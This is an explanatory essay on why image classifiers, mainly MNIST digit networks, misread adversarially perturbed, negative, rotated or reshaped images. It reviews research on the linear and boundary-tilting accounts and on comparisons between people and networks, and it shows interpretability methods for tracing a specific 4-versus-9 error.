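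The paper tested this by giving images made to fool a maxout network to the linear softmax classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF network scores an image by its closeness to stored patterns, so its output is far from linear. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both misread an image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network and the maxout network both misread an image, they did so 54.3% of the time.

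The difference supports their suggestion, but agreement on more than half the images is high for a model meant to be the nonlinear contrast. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the RBF network itself behaves linearly to a considerable extent, though they accept that linearity doesn't account for all the shared mistakes. A changed 4 may also be closer to a 9 than to any other digit by almost any way of comparing images, in which case quite different classifiers would agree on the 9.

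### Where the account falls short

The RBF network poses another problem for the account, because it misclassified 55.4% of the digits altered by the fast gradient sign method. Goodfellow and colleagues describe such networks as "naturally immune", meaning that their confidence is low when they are wrong. The network's confidence averaged 1.2% on its mistakes, against 60.6% on clean test digits. A ten-digit softmax could never go that low, since its highest probability is at least 10%. Low confidence is useful if the system can abstain, but a system that must return a digit still misses more than half of the altered images.

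There is also evidence that networks are too nonlinear for the linear account to be complete. In an exactly linear two-class classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so recomputing it would gain nothing. But methods that take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one fool networks more reliably than the single step does. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this counts against the linear account and suggests that local nonlinearity is important.

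The most detailed criticism comes from Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They accept that the shift in a linear classifier's score grows with the number of pixels, but point out that the score grows too. If an image has fifty times as many pixels and the weights keep the same pattern, both the shift caused by the perturbation and the score it has to overcome are fifty times as large.

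To test whether more pixels make digits easier to miss, researchers enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, added a little noise to both versions, and trained a linear classifier on each. Both classifiers had an error of 2.7%. Making them miss 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. In both cases, that is a root-mean-square change of 0.16 per pixel, so the extra pixels did not make the digits easier to miss.

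Tanay and Griffin also built two classes of images for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives every pixel on the right about the same weight. Its answer changes only when the right half is shifted past mid-grey towards the other colour, and by then a person's answer would change too. This classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and many pixels are not enough to cause adversarial examples.

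If pixel values had no limits, the change per pixel needed to fool a linear classifier would be the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weight differences. This ratio is 3 ÷ 39.2, or 0.077, in the invented example and 0.5 for the black and white images. The example therefore works only because I gave it a small margin and a large sum of weight differences, and the linear account doesn't explain why training should produce that combination.

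In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank large colour images to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained 192 deep networks, each on one size. The larger the images, the smaller the change per pixel usually needed to fool a network. For one network that classified photographs of seeds after JPEG compression, the root-mean-square change needed to fool it on 90% of the images fell from 0.0054 at the smallest size to 0.0026 at the largest.

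This doesn't contradict Tanay and Griffin's result, because their enlarged digits contained no new detail and their classifiers were linear. A 400-by-400-pixel photograph has fine texture that the 64-by-64 version lacks, and a deep network may depend on it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces together with the data, or from the design of the networks.

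In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) support one part of the linear account and undermine another. For each of 100 correctly classified colour photographs, they searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary was close. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next and was mostly similar in random directions between them. This suggests that misses occupy broad regions rather than isolated pockets.

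But they also found that adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images, moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. If linearity were the cause, a flatter boundary should have made the network easier to fool. The result also complicates a measure in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), which treats a larger loss of accuracy under the fast gradient sign method as a sign that a network is more linear. A network with a flat but distant boundary would lose little accuracy and so appear nonlinear.

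### Why training leaves the boundary so close

Training lowers the loss on the training images but doesn't require the network to give the same answer for nearby images, a point made in the 2014 reading-group notes. Even ten million images leave big gaps in pixel space, so a network can behave erratically in those gaps and still do what it was trained to do. This explains why training permits a decision boundary close to a training image, but not why it produces one so regularly.

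Tanay and Griffin argue that small changes can fool a linear classifier because its boundary is tilted. Some pixels near the edge of the image are blank in almost every digit. Giving one of them a large weight hardly affects the score of any ordinary digit, so accuracy stays the same, but changing that pixel can now shift the margin. The same is true of any combination of pixels that barely varies in the data. In one of their calculations, the data vary a million times less along one direction than along another. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle along the first direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of the images but brings the boundary very close to nearly all of them.

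Classifiers tilt in this way when they overfit, or fit accidental details of the training images. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting. The three linear classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. As the weight penalty rose, the distortion needed to fool them rose from 0.062 to 0.14. All three were equally linear, so linearity cannot explain the difference. But test error also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

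Overfitting is a less certain explanation for the misses of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues put a penalty on the weights in the first layer of a maxout network. Even a small penalty left the network with an error above 5% on its training digits, and smaller penalties did not improve its test accuracy. They also report that other common remedies for overfitting, such as dropout (switching off random units during training), do not make networks much harder to fool.

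Mathematical work since then points to the training procedure. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks trained by an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It proves that in some settings training ends at a network that doesn't resist small perturbations, even though there are networks that do resist them and classify all the training data correctly. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that the same tendency in training can lead to networks that generalise well but are easy to fool, the combination that puzzled Szegedy and colleagues.

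*Feature Averaging* (2024) shows how training can make a network vulnerable to small changes. If a class consists of several clusters, as the digit 7 might with and without a crossbar, gradient descent tends to make a unit's weights average the clusters' features instead of learning each feature separately. A small perturbation can disturb this average more easily than it can disturb the individual features. The paper's proofs cover only two-layer networks and particular kinds of data, so they don't establish that this happens in a convolutional network trained on MNIST.

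Training may not be the whole cause either. Vardi and colleagues cite earlier proofs that small perturbations can change the output of certain untrained ReLU networks with random weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) studies the same question for convolutional networks, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) claims that most of them have this weakness. A random network has learned nothing about digits, so its sensitivity must come from its structure and the number of its inputs.

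Researchers still disagree about how much each of these causes contributes. Gorton and Lewis (2025) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there was no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. They proposed that the main cause may be superposition, the storage of more features in a layer than it has dimensions. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues wrote that there was still no consensus.

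## Large changes that people see past

The misses constructed so far lie close to ordinary digits because the search was for the shortest perturbation. Networks also miss images that lie far from any digit they trained on, such as white chalk on a blackboard or a crooked scan, and finding these takes no search. People can still read the digit, although a large share of the pixels may have changed completely.

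### Negative images

A negative image swaps light and dark, so each pixel value x becomes 1 − x. Suppose a 3 covers 100 of the 784 pixels with full ink and leaves the rest blank. Its negative differs from it by 1 at every pixel, so the L2 distance between them is √784, or 28, the largest possible for images of this size. The negative is also at least 24 away from any other digit that covers 100 pixels, while two such digits are never more than about 14 apart. By comparison, a change with an L2 norm of 1.6 was enough to fool the 100-unit network of Szegedy and colleagues.

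In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained networks on ordinary images and tested them on both ordinary and negative images. They used MNIST, German traffic signs in 43 classes, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For the signs and photographs, they used small versions of VGG, a deeper convolutional design.

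| Who or what classified | Images | Ordinary | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| LeNet-5, trained with shifts and reflections | MNIST | 99.25% | 12.38% |
| Small VGG | Traffic signs, colour | 98.54% | 12.66% |
| Small VGG | Traffic signs, grey | 98.12% | 12.29% |
| Small VGG, deepest version | CIFAR-10 | 84.01% | 47.88% |
| Ten people | Traffic signs, colour | 98.48% | 97.31% |
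| Ten people | Traffic signs, grey | 98.00% | 96.41% |

The people in this experiment matched traffic signs to example pictures of each class. They had to pick one of the classes and did not know that some of the images were negatives. Their accuracy fell by between one and two percentage points, while the network's fell by 86. This is a fair comparison of people and networks, but only for signs. For digits, Hosseini and colleagues assumed that swapping light and dark does not change which digit people read. Anyone who has read numbers off a blackboard will probably agree, but a test with human readers would be better evidence.

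LeNet-5's 34.65% accuracy on negatives is well above the roughly 10% expected from guessing, so some of what it learned carries over. Its wrong answers were disproportionately 4s and 6s. Its accuracy on negatives fell as training went on, while its accuracy on ordinary test digits stayed high.

The strangest result is in the second row of the table. Adding shifted and mirrored copies to the training set lowered accuracy on negatives to near chance, even though such copies are supposed to make a network less dependent on incidental details. Hosseini and colleagues repeated the experiment several times and got similar results. They think the extra copies made the network fit the look of the training images even more closely. But they added both kinds of copy together, so it isn't clear which caused the drop. The mirrored copies are also odd training material, since people don't write mirrored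 2s or 7s.

The CIFAR-10 networks kept more of their accuracy, which Hosseini and colleagues attribute to the variety of colours in the photographs. A bird can be dark against a light sky or pale against dark leaves, so a network that relied on one arrangement would get many training birds wrong, whereas an MNIST digit is always ink on a bare background. Their explanation is plausible, but CIFAR-10 differs from the other two datasets in many other ways, and the networks differ too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of colour.

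### What a negative does to a linear classifier

For a classifier with no hidden layers, simple algebra shows why negatives are so damaging. The score of one digit is

s = w·x + b,

where w·x multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds the results, and b is a constant called the bias. Replacing every pixel x by 1 − x gives

score of the negative = (sum of w) − w·x + b = (sum of w) + 2b − s.

The original score now appears with a minus sign, so the higher a digit's score was before, the lower it is now. The remaining term, (sum of w) + 2b, doesn't depend on the image. It equals the digit's score for a completely inked image plus its score for a blank one.

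If this constant is the same for all ten digits, the ranking reverses exactly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image of a 3 scores 6 for the digit 3, 4 for 5 and 1 for 8, and that every constant is 5. Subtracting each score from 5 gives the negative's scores, which are −1, 1 and 4. The classifier outputs 8 and ranks 3, the correct answer, last.

If the constants are unequal, the classifier can still get the negative of the 3 right. When the constant for 3 is 11 instead of 5, the negative's scores are 5, 1 and 4, so the classifier outputs 3. But it will now output 3 for many other negatives as well. An 8 that originally scored 1 for 3, 4 for 5 and 6 for 8 scores 10, 1 and −1 as a negative, so it is also classified as a 3. In general, the classifier gets a negative right only if the correct digit's constant exceeds each other digit's constant by more than its original score exceeded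 that digit's score. The digits that the classifier originally recognised by the widest margin are therefore the hardest to get right as negatives.

Training on ordinary digits does little to control these constants, because no training image is completely inked or completely blank. Some corner pixels never contain ink in the training images. In a linear softmax classifier, the slope of the loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the value of its pixel, so the weight of an always-blank pixel stays at its starting value unless a penalty shrinks it. In a negative, these pixels are at full ink, so their weights affect the output. A linear classifier would therefore tend to favour a few digits for reasons unrelated to the image. LeNet-5's preference for 4 and 6 looks similar, although the algebra doesn't apply to it directly because it has hidden layers.

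### A bound on the two accuracies

Bergman (2019), in *Symmetry constrained machine learning*, proved that the same reversal happens in some networks with hidden layers. The proof needs three conditions.

- Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so that taking the negative changes x to −x.
- Every hidden unit applies the function tanh, which is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).
- No unit has a bias.

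Under these conditions, changing the sign of every pixel changes the sign of every weighted sum in the first layer, and therefore of every output of that layer. The same happens in the next layer, and so on up to the logits. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit, so before the final division each digit's value v becomes 1/v. The most probable digit becomes the least probable. Every image that the network gets right is then one whose negative it gets wrong, which gives

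accuracy on ordinary images + accuracy on their negatives ≤ 1.

A network of this kind that is right on 99% of ordinary digits can be right on at most 1% of their negatives. Training that raises its accuracy on ordinary digits lowers that limit.

Bergman tested this on 8-by-8 images of digits, using a very small network with hidden layers of ten and five units.

| Biases | Training images | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on negatives |
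| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Ordinary | 84% | 0.1% |
| No | Ordinary and negative | 12% | 9% |
| Yes | Ordinary | 81% | 2% |
| Yes | Ordinary and negative | 68% | 69% |

The second row is well below what the bound allows. The usual training loss suggests that a fully trained network would come close to guessing, rather than get half of each kind right, as Bergman expected it might. This loss is minus the logarithm of the correct digit's probability. If an image and its negative are both labelled 3 and their logits are exact opposites, the sum of the two losses is smallest when all ten logits are equal. Training then pushes the network towards giving every digit a probability of 10%.

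Biases remove the bound, and in the last row the two accuracies add up to 137%. But the third row shows that having biases isn't enough. Bergman argues that if all the biases are tiny and the network is shallow, the total can exceed 100% only slightly, although a deep network could amplify small biases into a large difference. Also, nothing in training on ordinary digits alone pushes the biases toward values that help with negatives.

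LeNet-5's accuracies in the experiment by Hosseini and colleagues add up to about 134%. The bound does not apply to the network because it meets none of the conditions: its pixels run from 0 to 1, it has biases, and it uses operations that are not odd. A ReLU turns 2 into 2 but −2 into 0. Max pooling, which this version used in place of averaging, keeps the largest value in each block, so reversing all the signs makes it pick a different pixel instead of reversing its output.

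So a negative doesn't necessarily make LeNet-5 rank the digits backwards. The network could label negatives correctly if its features ignored the direction of contrast, but ordinary training doesn't reliably produce such features. On a negative, the first section's filter for the right-hand edge of a stroke gives a large output along the left-hand edge. Every edge of the 3 is still in the image, but the later layers receive maps of the wrong edges. Filters designed to ignore the direction of contrast can restore accuracy on negatives.

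### Shifts and rotations

Moving a digit is another large change in pixel space. The vertical stroke from the first section is two pixels wide and twenty high. Moving it one pixel sideways produces a change with an L2 norm of 6.3, and moving it two pixels produces one of 8.9. Moving it further doesn't increase the norm, because the old and new strokes no longer overlap. A barely visible shift of two pixels is therefore as large in pixel space as an obvious shift of ten.

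*Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a 1995 comparison by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, describes a distance measure that allows for such changes. If someone rotates a 3 slowly, its point in pixel space traces a curve. For small angles the curve is almost straight, so the rotated image is roughly x + a·t, where x is the original image, a is the angle and t lists how much each pixel changes per degree. Shifts, changes of size and changes of line thickness each add another direction like t. The images reachable through small changes of these kinds form an approximately flat surface around the original, called its tangent plane. The distance between two digits is then the distance between their planes, which is how close small distortions can bring them.

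A classifier that gives each test digit the label of the nearest training digit by this measure got 1.1% of MNIST wrong. One that used plain L2 distance and the three nearest digits got 2.4% wrong, even though slanted digits had been straightened first. The image sizes also differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it supports the idea that much of the L2 distance between digits is irrelevant to which digit they are.

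Convolution helps with shifts but doesn't make the network's output independent of position. LeNet-5 halves its maps twice, so a shift of four pixels moves the contents of its last maps by about one cell. The fully connected layer that follows has separate weights for every cell, so the logits can change. Even the half-pixel offset that Yadav and Bottou found in MNIST mattered. The design helps even less with rotation, because a filter for vertical edges responds weakly to a tilted edge.

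Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2017 that rotating and shifting an image can be enough to make a convolutional network misclassify it, if one picks the worst combination for each image. With angles from −30 to 30 degrees in one-degree steps and shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, each digit has 61 × 7 × 7 = 2,989 versions, few enough for a computer to try them all. MNIST digits have a blank border about four pixels wide, so these shifts rarely cut off any ink.

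The result depends heavily on how one counts misses. Suppose a network misses 0.1% of the rotated and shifted versions, an average of three misses per digit. If the misses are spread evenly, the network misreads at least one version of every digit, but if they are concentrated on a few badly written digits, it reads every version of most digits correctly. Test results should therefore include both the average accuracy and the share of digits for which no version causes a miss.

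### Testing one kind of change at a time

When an image is rotated, blurred and faded at once, it's unclear which change caused a miss. It is better to start with digits that the network classifies correctly and change one thing, such as the angle, in steps. Recording the margin at each step shows where it first becomes negative. People should be shown the same images, because an error counts as a miss only if they can still read the digit. For example, a 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so a network shouldn't be expected to classify it as a 6.

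Altering an image in one way can also alter it in ways that are easy to miss. When a 28-by-28 image is rotated by ten degrees, each new pixel value is calculated from several old ones, which softens the edges of the strokes. A useful control is to rotate the digit by ten degrees and then back again. The digit is then upright but has been softened twice, so if the network now misses it, the cause may be the softening rather than the angle.

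MNIST-C, a test set from 2019, follows this principle. It contains the standard test digits with one corruption applied at a time, such as blur, fog or stray lines drawn across the image. Results for each corruption are more informative than a single average, because a network can do well on blur and badly on fog. Like a partial negative, fog puts grey where training images almost always had a blank background, so it involves weights that ordinary digits rarely use.

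### Different writers

The longest-known such failure involved no artificial change. Before MNIST existed, NIST, the US standards institute, ran a digit recognition competition. LeCun and colleagues report that many competitors had error rates below 1% on digits they had set aside from the training data, and were distressed to do much worse on the test data. NIST then disclosed that the training digits came from census workers and the test digits from students, whom LeCun and colleagues call uncooperative.

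The competition shows that a low error rate can depend on who wrote the digits. It is harder to tell how many of the extra errors were false negatives. A negative image or a rotated digit can be compared with its original, but the students' digits had no originals to compare them with, and LeCun and colleagues note that some were very ambiguous.

An earlier set of 1,200 digits had the opposite problem. Twelve friends of the researchers wrote the digits in boxes as instructed, and classifiers soon exceeded 99% accuracy, so the researchers abandoned the set as too easy. They next used digits from postal codes, but the software that split the codes into separate digits damaged about 2% of the test images. For example, a vertical piece of a 7 looked like a 1 with the wrong label.

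In response, MNIST's makers mixed the two groups and split the 500 student writers, with 250 in the training set and the other 250 in the test set. This was reasonable because the theory they used to choose a classifier's size assumes that training and test data come from the same source. But it also means that MNIST's test set measures performance on new writers from familiar groups, and no longer includes the change of group that had hurt the competitors' results.

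LeCun and colleagues mention that the LeNet networks also did poorly on rare, atypical digits within MNIST. They pass on the explanation that a network of fixed size has too much freedom where training examples are scarce and too little where they are plentiful. A negative is an extreme case because there are no training examples like it.

### Silhouettes and broken outlines

The most recent large comparison of people and networks uses pictures of animals and objects. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published it in iScience in 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. Some pictures became solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no outline. Still others showed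 rows of small objects that kept the inner detail but not the overall shape.

None of the networks matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. They consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. The Swiss financial site cash.ch reports that people still named the animal or object easily, while most networks failed and gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" or "nematode" for cats and butterflies. These mistakes differ from calling a 3 a 5, because "chain mail" is a fair description of what fills the outline. The network has arguably labelled the filling instead of the shape. People also tend to take a picture's outline as its subject, which helps them in this task. But "chain mail" is still an error for a system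 meant to recognise cats, since people can see the cat.

Digits have no fur or other texture, so a digit classifier can't make exactly this mistake. It can still rely on local details, such as the sharp edge of a stroke, rather than the whole shape. A large 3 drawn with small crosses would test for this.

Neural networks' preference for texture is well established for photographs. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* summarises earlier findings that people favour shape when shape and texture conflict, while networks depend more on texture and lose more accuracy when it is misleading. People also use texture, and some research suggests that they rely mainly on it when they have to recognise something extremely quickly.

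Broken outlines remove texture and also interrupt the shape. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compared 50 people with over a thousand models on objects whose outlines had been cut into fragments. People stayed accurate on heavily fragmented outlines that left most models near chance. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) describe a comparison of the same size in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, with 1,038 networks and 12 everyday categories such as bananas and shovels.

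Convolutional networks seem able to overcome this limit. Doshi (2025) found that networks trained in the standard way to recognise objects don't join aligned edge fragments into longer contours, but that further training can teach them to. So a network capable of learning to join fragments may not learn to if its training images never require it. The same explanation could apply to LeNet-5's results on negatives.

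### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Newer training methods have narrowed the gap. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests networks on pairs of images that arrange the same pieces to show different objects. To recognise both objects, a network must use the arrangement of the pieces. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information among them, scored best. The best of these were trained either without labels or by matching images to text. Networks of similar accuracy trained on labels alone scored lower.

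The strong models depended on exchanging information between distant patches. Restricting each patch to its neighbours made performance collapse. Networks can therefore all score well on ordinary photographs yet differ in how much they use the whole shape.

Kato, He and colleagues found a similar but limited advantage. According to cash.ch, models trained on images together with text were considerably closer to people overall, but lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue left. The improvement in their experiment may therefore depend less on shape than the improvement on visual anagrams does. The two tests differ in that silhouettes, unlike anagrams, have no texture.

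Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can be asked directly what number is in a picture. The Turing Eye Test of 2025 included characters hidden in larger scenes and in fields of coloured dots, like the plates used to test colour vision. People read the characters easily, but the models of that year failed almost completely. Newer models have since replaced them, and the test would have to be rerun to find out whether the weakness remains.

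Researchers at the University of Auckland gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini clinical vision tests designed for people. Senior author Katherine Storrs says in Inside Government's *Auckland researchers find blindspots in AI vision* (2026) that the systems were excellent at recognising objects but bad at seemingly simpler tasks, such as comparing the lengths of lines or unfamiliar shapes. A plain 3 is a very familiar shape, so this result gives no reason to expect these systems to misread one. It does suggest that they would have more trouble with a 3 in a form they have rarely seen, which is also where LeNet-5 failed.

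## Tracing where the evidence for the digit is lost

Editing an image and checking whether the label changes shows when a network fails, but explaining a particular miss requires looking at what the network computes between the pixels and the label.

Suppose a panel of readers agrees that an image is a 4 and the network outputs 9. The two digits differ mainly at the top, where many people leave a gap between the arms of a 4 but a 9 has a closed loop. The network may not have detected the gap, or it may have detected it but given it too little weight or responded to something else.

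### Comparing the missed 4 with one the network reads

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a given image. To tell which activations are unusual for a misclassified 4, a researcher needs to compare them with those for a 4 that the network classifies correctly. For a constructed miss, the original image is the ideal comparison because the two images differ only by the perturbation. A natural miss has no original, so the best substitutes are several correctly classified 4s of similar slant, size and stroke thickness. Several are needed because any single pair of digits also has differences unrelated to the miss.

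The researcher runs all the digits through the network and saves the activations of every layer. In LeNet-5 these are the six maps, the sixteen maps, the 120 numbers and the 84 numbers. At each layer, the researcher can measure how far the missed 4 is from the average correctly read 4 and from the average 9. If the missed 4 is nearer to the 4s in the six maps but nearer to the 9s after the second pooling step, the steps in between are worth examining. For instance, a narrow gap at the top of the 4 might be barely detectable after pooling.

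These distances narrow the search but don't prove where the evidence is lost. A layer contains many quantities that later layers don't use, so a large difference may have no effect on the label.

### Splitting the margin

The last step of the network is easier to analyse. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) treats a deep network as a feature extractor followed by a linear decision layer. As in a linear classifier, the margin between 4 and 9 is then exactly the sum of the features' contributions plus a constant. Each feature contributes its value multiplied by the difference between its weight for 4 and its weight for 9. The invented example below leaves out the constant.

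| Feature | Activation | Weight for 4 minus weight for 9 | Contribution to the margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed top | 0.9 | −3.0 | −2.7 |
| Open arms | 0.2 | +3.5 | +0.7 |
| Stem | 1.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | | | −1.9 |

If 4 and 9 are the only choices, softmax gives the 9 a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.9), or 87%. The stem has the largest activation but has little effect on the choice, because both digits have a stem. The closed top seems to cause the error.

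That conclusion depends on which digit is used for comparison. For example, a correctly read 4 might have a closed top of 0.1, open arms of 0.9 and a stem of 1.0. Its margin would be −0.3 + 3.15 + 0.1 = 2.95, which is 4.85 higher than the missed digit's. The closed top accounts for 2.4 of the difference and the open arms for 2.45. Compared with this 4, the weak response to the arms lowered the missed digit's margin slightly more than the false loop did, even though the arms' contribution in the table is positive.

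Real decision layers are much harder to interpret. Wong and colleagues studied a ResNet-50, a deep network for photographs, with 2,048 features. They refitted its decision layer so that each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes used only 20 to 30 of them, which lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%. When they restricted each class to its ten most heavily weighted features, the refitted layer still reached 69.8%, but the original layer fell to 58.5%. A list of the top ten features therefore leaves out much of what an ordinary network uses.

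They also showed paid workers pictures of five features that the network used for an unnamed class, and asked them which of three photographs fitted the class best. The workers chose the network's top-scoring photograph 63% of the time for the refitted layer and 36% for the original, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

### Putting activations back

If the closed-top activation caused the miss, lowering it should make the network output 4. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a margin of −0.6 + 0.7 + 0.1 = +0.2, and the network outputs 4 with a probability of 55%.

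Making this change in the last hidden layer only repeats the arithmetic of the table. The researcher learns something new by changing an earlier layer, because the layers after it then respond in ways that the table doesn't show. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method, activation patching, as substituting part of a layer's activity from one run of the network into another. Here, the researcher copies some activations from the run on a correctly read 4 into the run on the missed 4, lets the network finish, and records the margin.

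Copying a whole layer from the correctly read 4 can't show where the evidence is lost. In a network like LeNet-5, each layer receives only the output of the one before it, so everything after the copied layer would be the same as for the correctly read 4, and the network would be certain to output 4. Locating the loss requires copying a single map, or one region of a map, at a time. As a control, copying the same region from a correctly read 9 should not restore the 4.

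Giving the missed 4 the correctly read 4's value for closed top (0.1) raises its margin to +0.5, and giving it the correctly read 4's value for open arms (0.9) raises it to +0.55. Either change is enough to restore the 4. Swapping in the other direction, giving the correctly read 4 the missed digit's value for closed top leaves its margin at +0.55, and giving it the missed digit's value for open arms leaves it at +0.5, so neither fault alone causes a miss. This miss needed both, and it can't be attributed to one feature.

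Some real misses are simpler. Wong and colleagues could correct over 30% of their refitted network's ImageNet errors by setting a single feature to zero. This removes misleading evidence, such as a false loop, but can't supply missing evidence, such as the open arms.

### Whether features have names

"Closed top" and "open arms" are invented features with convenient names. Szegedy and colleagues looked for real ones in a convolutional network trained on MNIST. They took one unit (a single number in a hidden layer) at a time and picked out the test digits that gave it the highest values. The digits for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, those for another a round stroke at the upper left, and those for a third a straight diagonal. A fourth unit seemed to respond to either a round stroke at the top or a straight one at the bottom, and almost all of its digits were 2s.

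They then gave all the units random weights, added up the weighted activations, and picked out the digits with the highest totals. These digits had as much in common as those picked out using single units. One random combination picked out digits with a loop at the lower left, and another picked out digits with a round stroke at the upper right. They found the same with photographs in AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random combinations for finding out what a layer represents.

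The evidence is only suggestive. The researchers judged the similarity by eye and report no results from independent readers. We would also expect some similarity whatever the combination measures. If a late layer already groups images by digit, the top images for almost any combination will come from one or two digits, and 2s, for example, tend to share a loop at the lower left. The highest-scoring images also provide little information about a unit when it is only moderately active, as it may be on a missed digit.

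Still, the result undermines explanations that go unit by unit. In the invented example, we can replace closed top and open arms with their sum, 1.1, and their difference, 0.7. Weights of 0.25 for the sum and −3.25 for the difference give contributions of 0.275 and −2.275. These add up to −2.0, the same total as before, and the same weights would reproduce the margin for any other digit. The miss can therefore be attributed either to a false loop, partly offset by the arms, or to a single feature, "more closed than open", and both accounts describe the network correctly.

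The final layer gives no reason to prefer one account over the other. Earlier layers give some reason to prefer the account based on single units, because functions such as ReLU act on each unit separately, but a unit can also respond to several overlapping features.

### Drawing the change that would restore the 4

Neither the margin nor the shortest path across the decision boundary in the final feature space depends on the features' names. The path follows the weights for 4 minus the weights for 9. In the invented example, it reaches the boundary when the closed top has fallen from 0.9 to 0.63 and the open arms have risen from 0.2 to 0.51. Going twice as far brings them to 0.36 and 0.83 and changes the margin from −1.9 to +1.9.

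*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) turns points on this path into counterfactual images, which show how an image would have to differ for the classifier to give another answer. Its method, Mirror-CFE, treats the boundary as a mirror. A number k gives the position on the path, from 0 at the original image through 0.5 at the boundary to 1 at the reflection. For each position, a second network, the generator, learns to draw an image that looks like a real digit and gets the intended probabilities from the classifier, which stays fixed.

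In one example, a ResNet-18 read a real 4 as a 9. The drawing changed gradually as k increased, and near k = 0.8 the top of the digit bent upwards. The network's confidence in 4 then rose sharply, which fits the idea that the shape of the top caused the miss.

This is a single case, and the visible change came well past the boundary at 0.5. The generator has also learned to make realistic digits, so it might draw an ordinary open 4 even if the classifier relied on something less visible. A direct check would be to bend the top of the original image by hand, leave every other pixel alone, and run the network again.

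During development, when Chowdhury and colleagues simply rewarded the generator for staying close to the original image, it learned to add imperceptible noise that changed the label. This produced adversarial examples instead of explanations, so they replaced that reward with one that ties distances between images to distances in the classifier's feature space.

To detect any remaining adversarial images, they blurred each counterfactual and classified it again. The digit pairs were 3 and 8, 4 and 9, and 5 and 6. The classifier gave the intended digit for nearly all the images drawn just past the boundary, and for 99% of them after blurring. For an earlier method, C3LT, blurring reduced the figure from 100% to 79%.

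The blurring test isn't reliable, though. On small pictures of clothing, Mirror-CFE scored 99% both before and after blurring, but Chowdhury and colleagues show three clothing examples just past the boundary and consider two of them adversarial.

### Reading features from the weights

A generator adds a second network that may itself mislead. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid this by choosing a classifier whose weights they can read. Its hidden layer is bilinear: each unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs together, instead of passing one sum through a function such as ReLU. The logit for a digit then depends only on products of pairs of inputs, and standard linear algebra can rewrite it as

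logit = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Here x is the image, and each v is an eigenvector, a pattern that one can display as a picture. The product v·x measures how well the image matches the pattern, and the constant λ sets how strongly the match counts. Because v·x is squared, a pattern with a positive λ can only raise the logit and one with a negative λ can only lower it.

Many of the leading patterns are easy to describe. For the digit 5, the two most important positive patterns detect the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. The leading negative pattern for 4 marks an area where ink would probably turn the 4 into a 9. The network therefore has something very like the invented "closed top", and finding it did not require looking at any images.

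The network relies mostly on a few patterns for each digit. In *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier study of such networks, keeping only ten patterns per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. A single negative pattern can also matter a lot. In the same study, the three images that best match the leading positive pattern for 1 are all 4s. The leading negative pattern for 1, which responds to a horizontal line in the middle, probably stops the network from calling them 1s. A 4 with a very faint crossbar might not activate this negative pattern strongly enough to prevent the mistake, although the study didn't test this.

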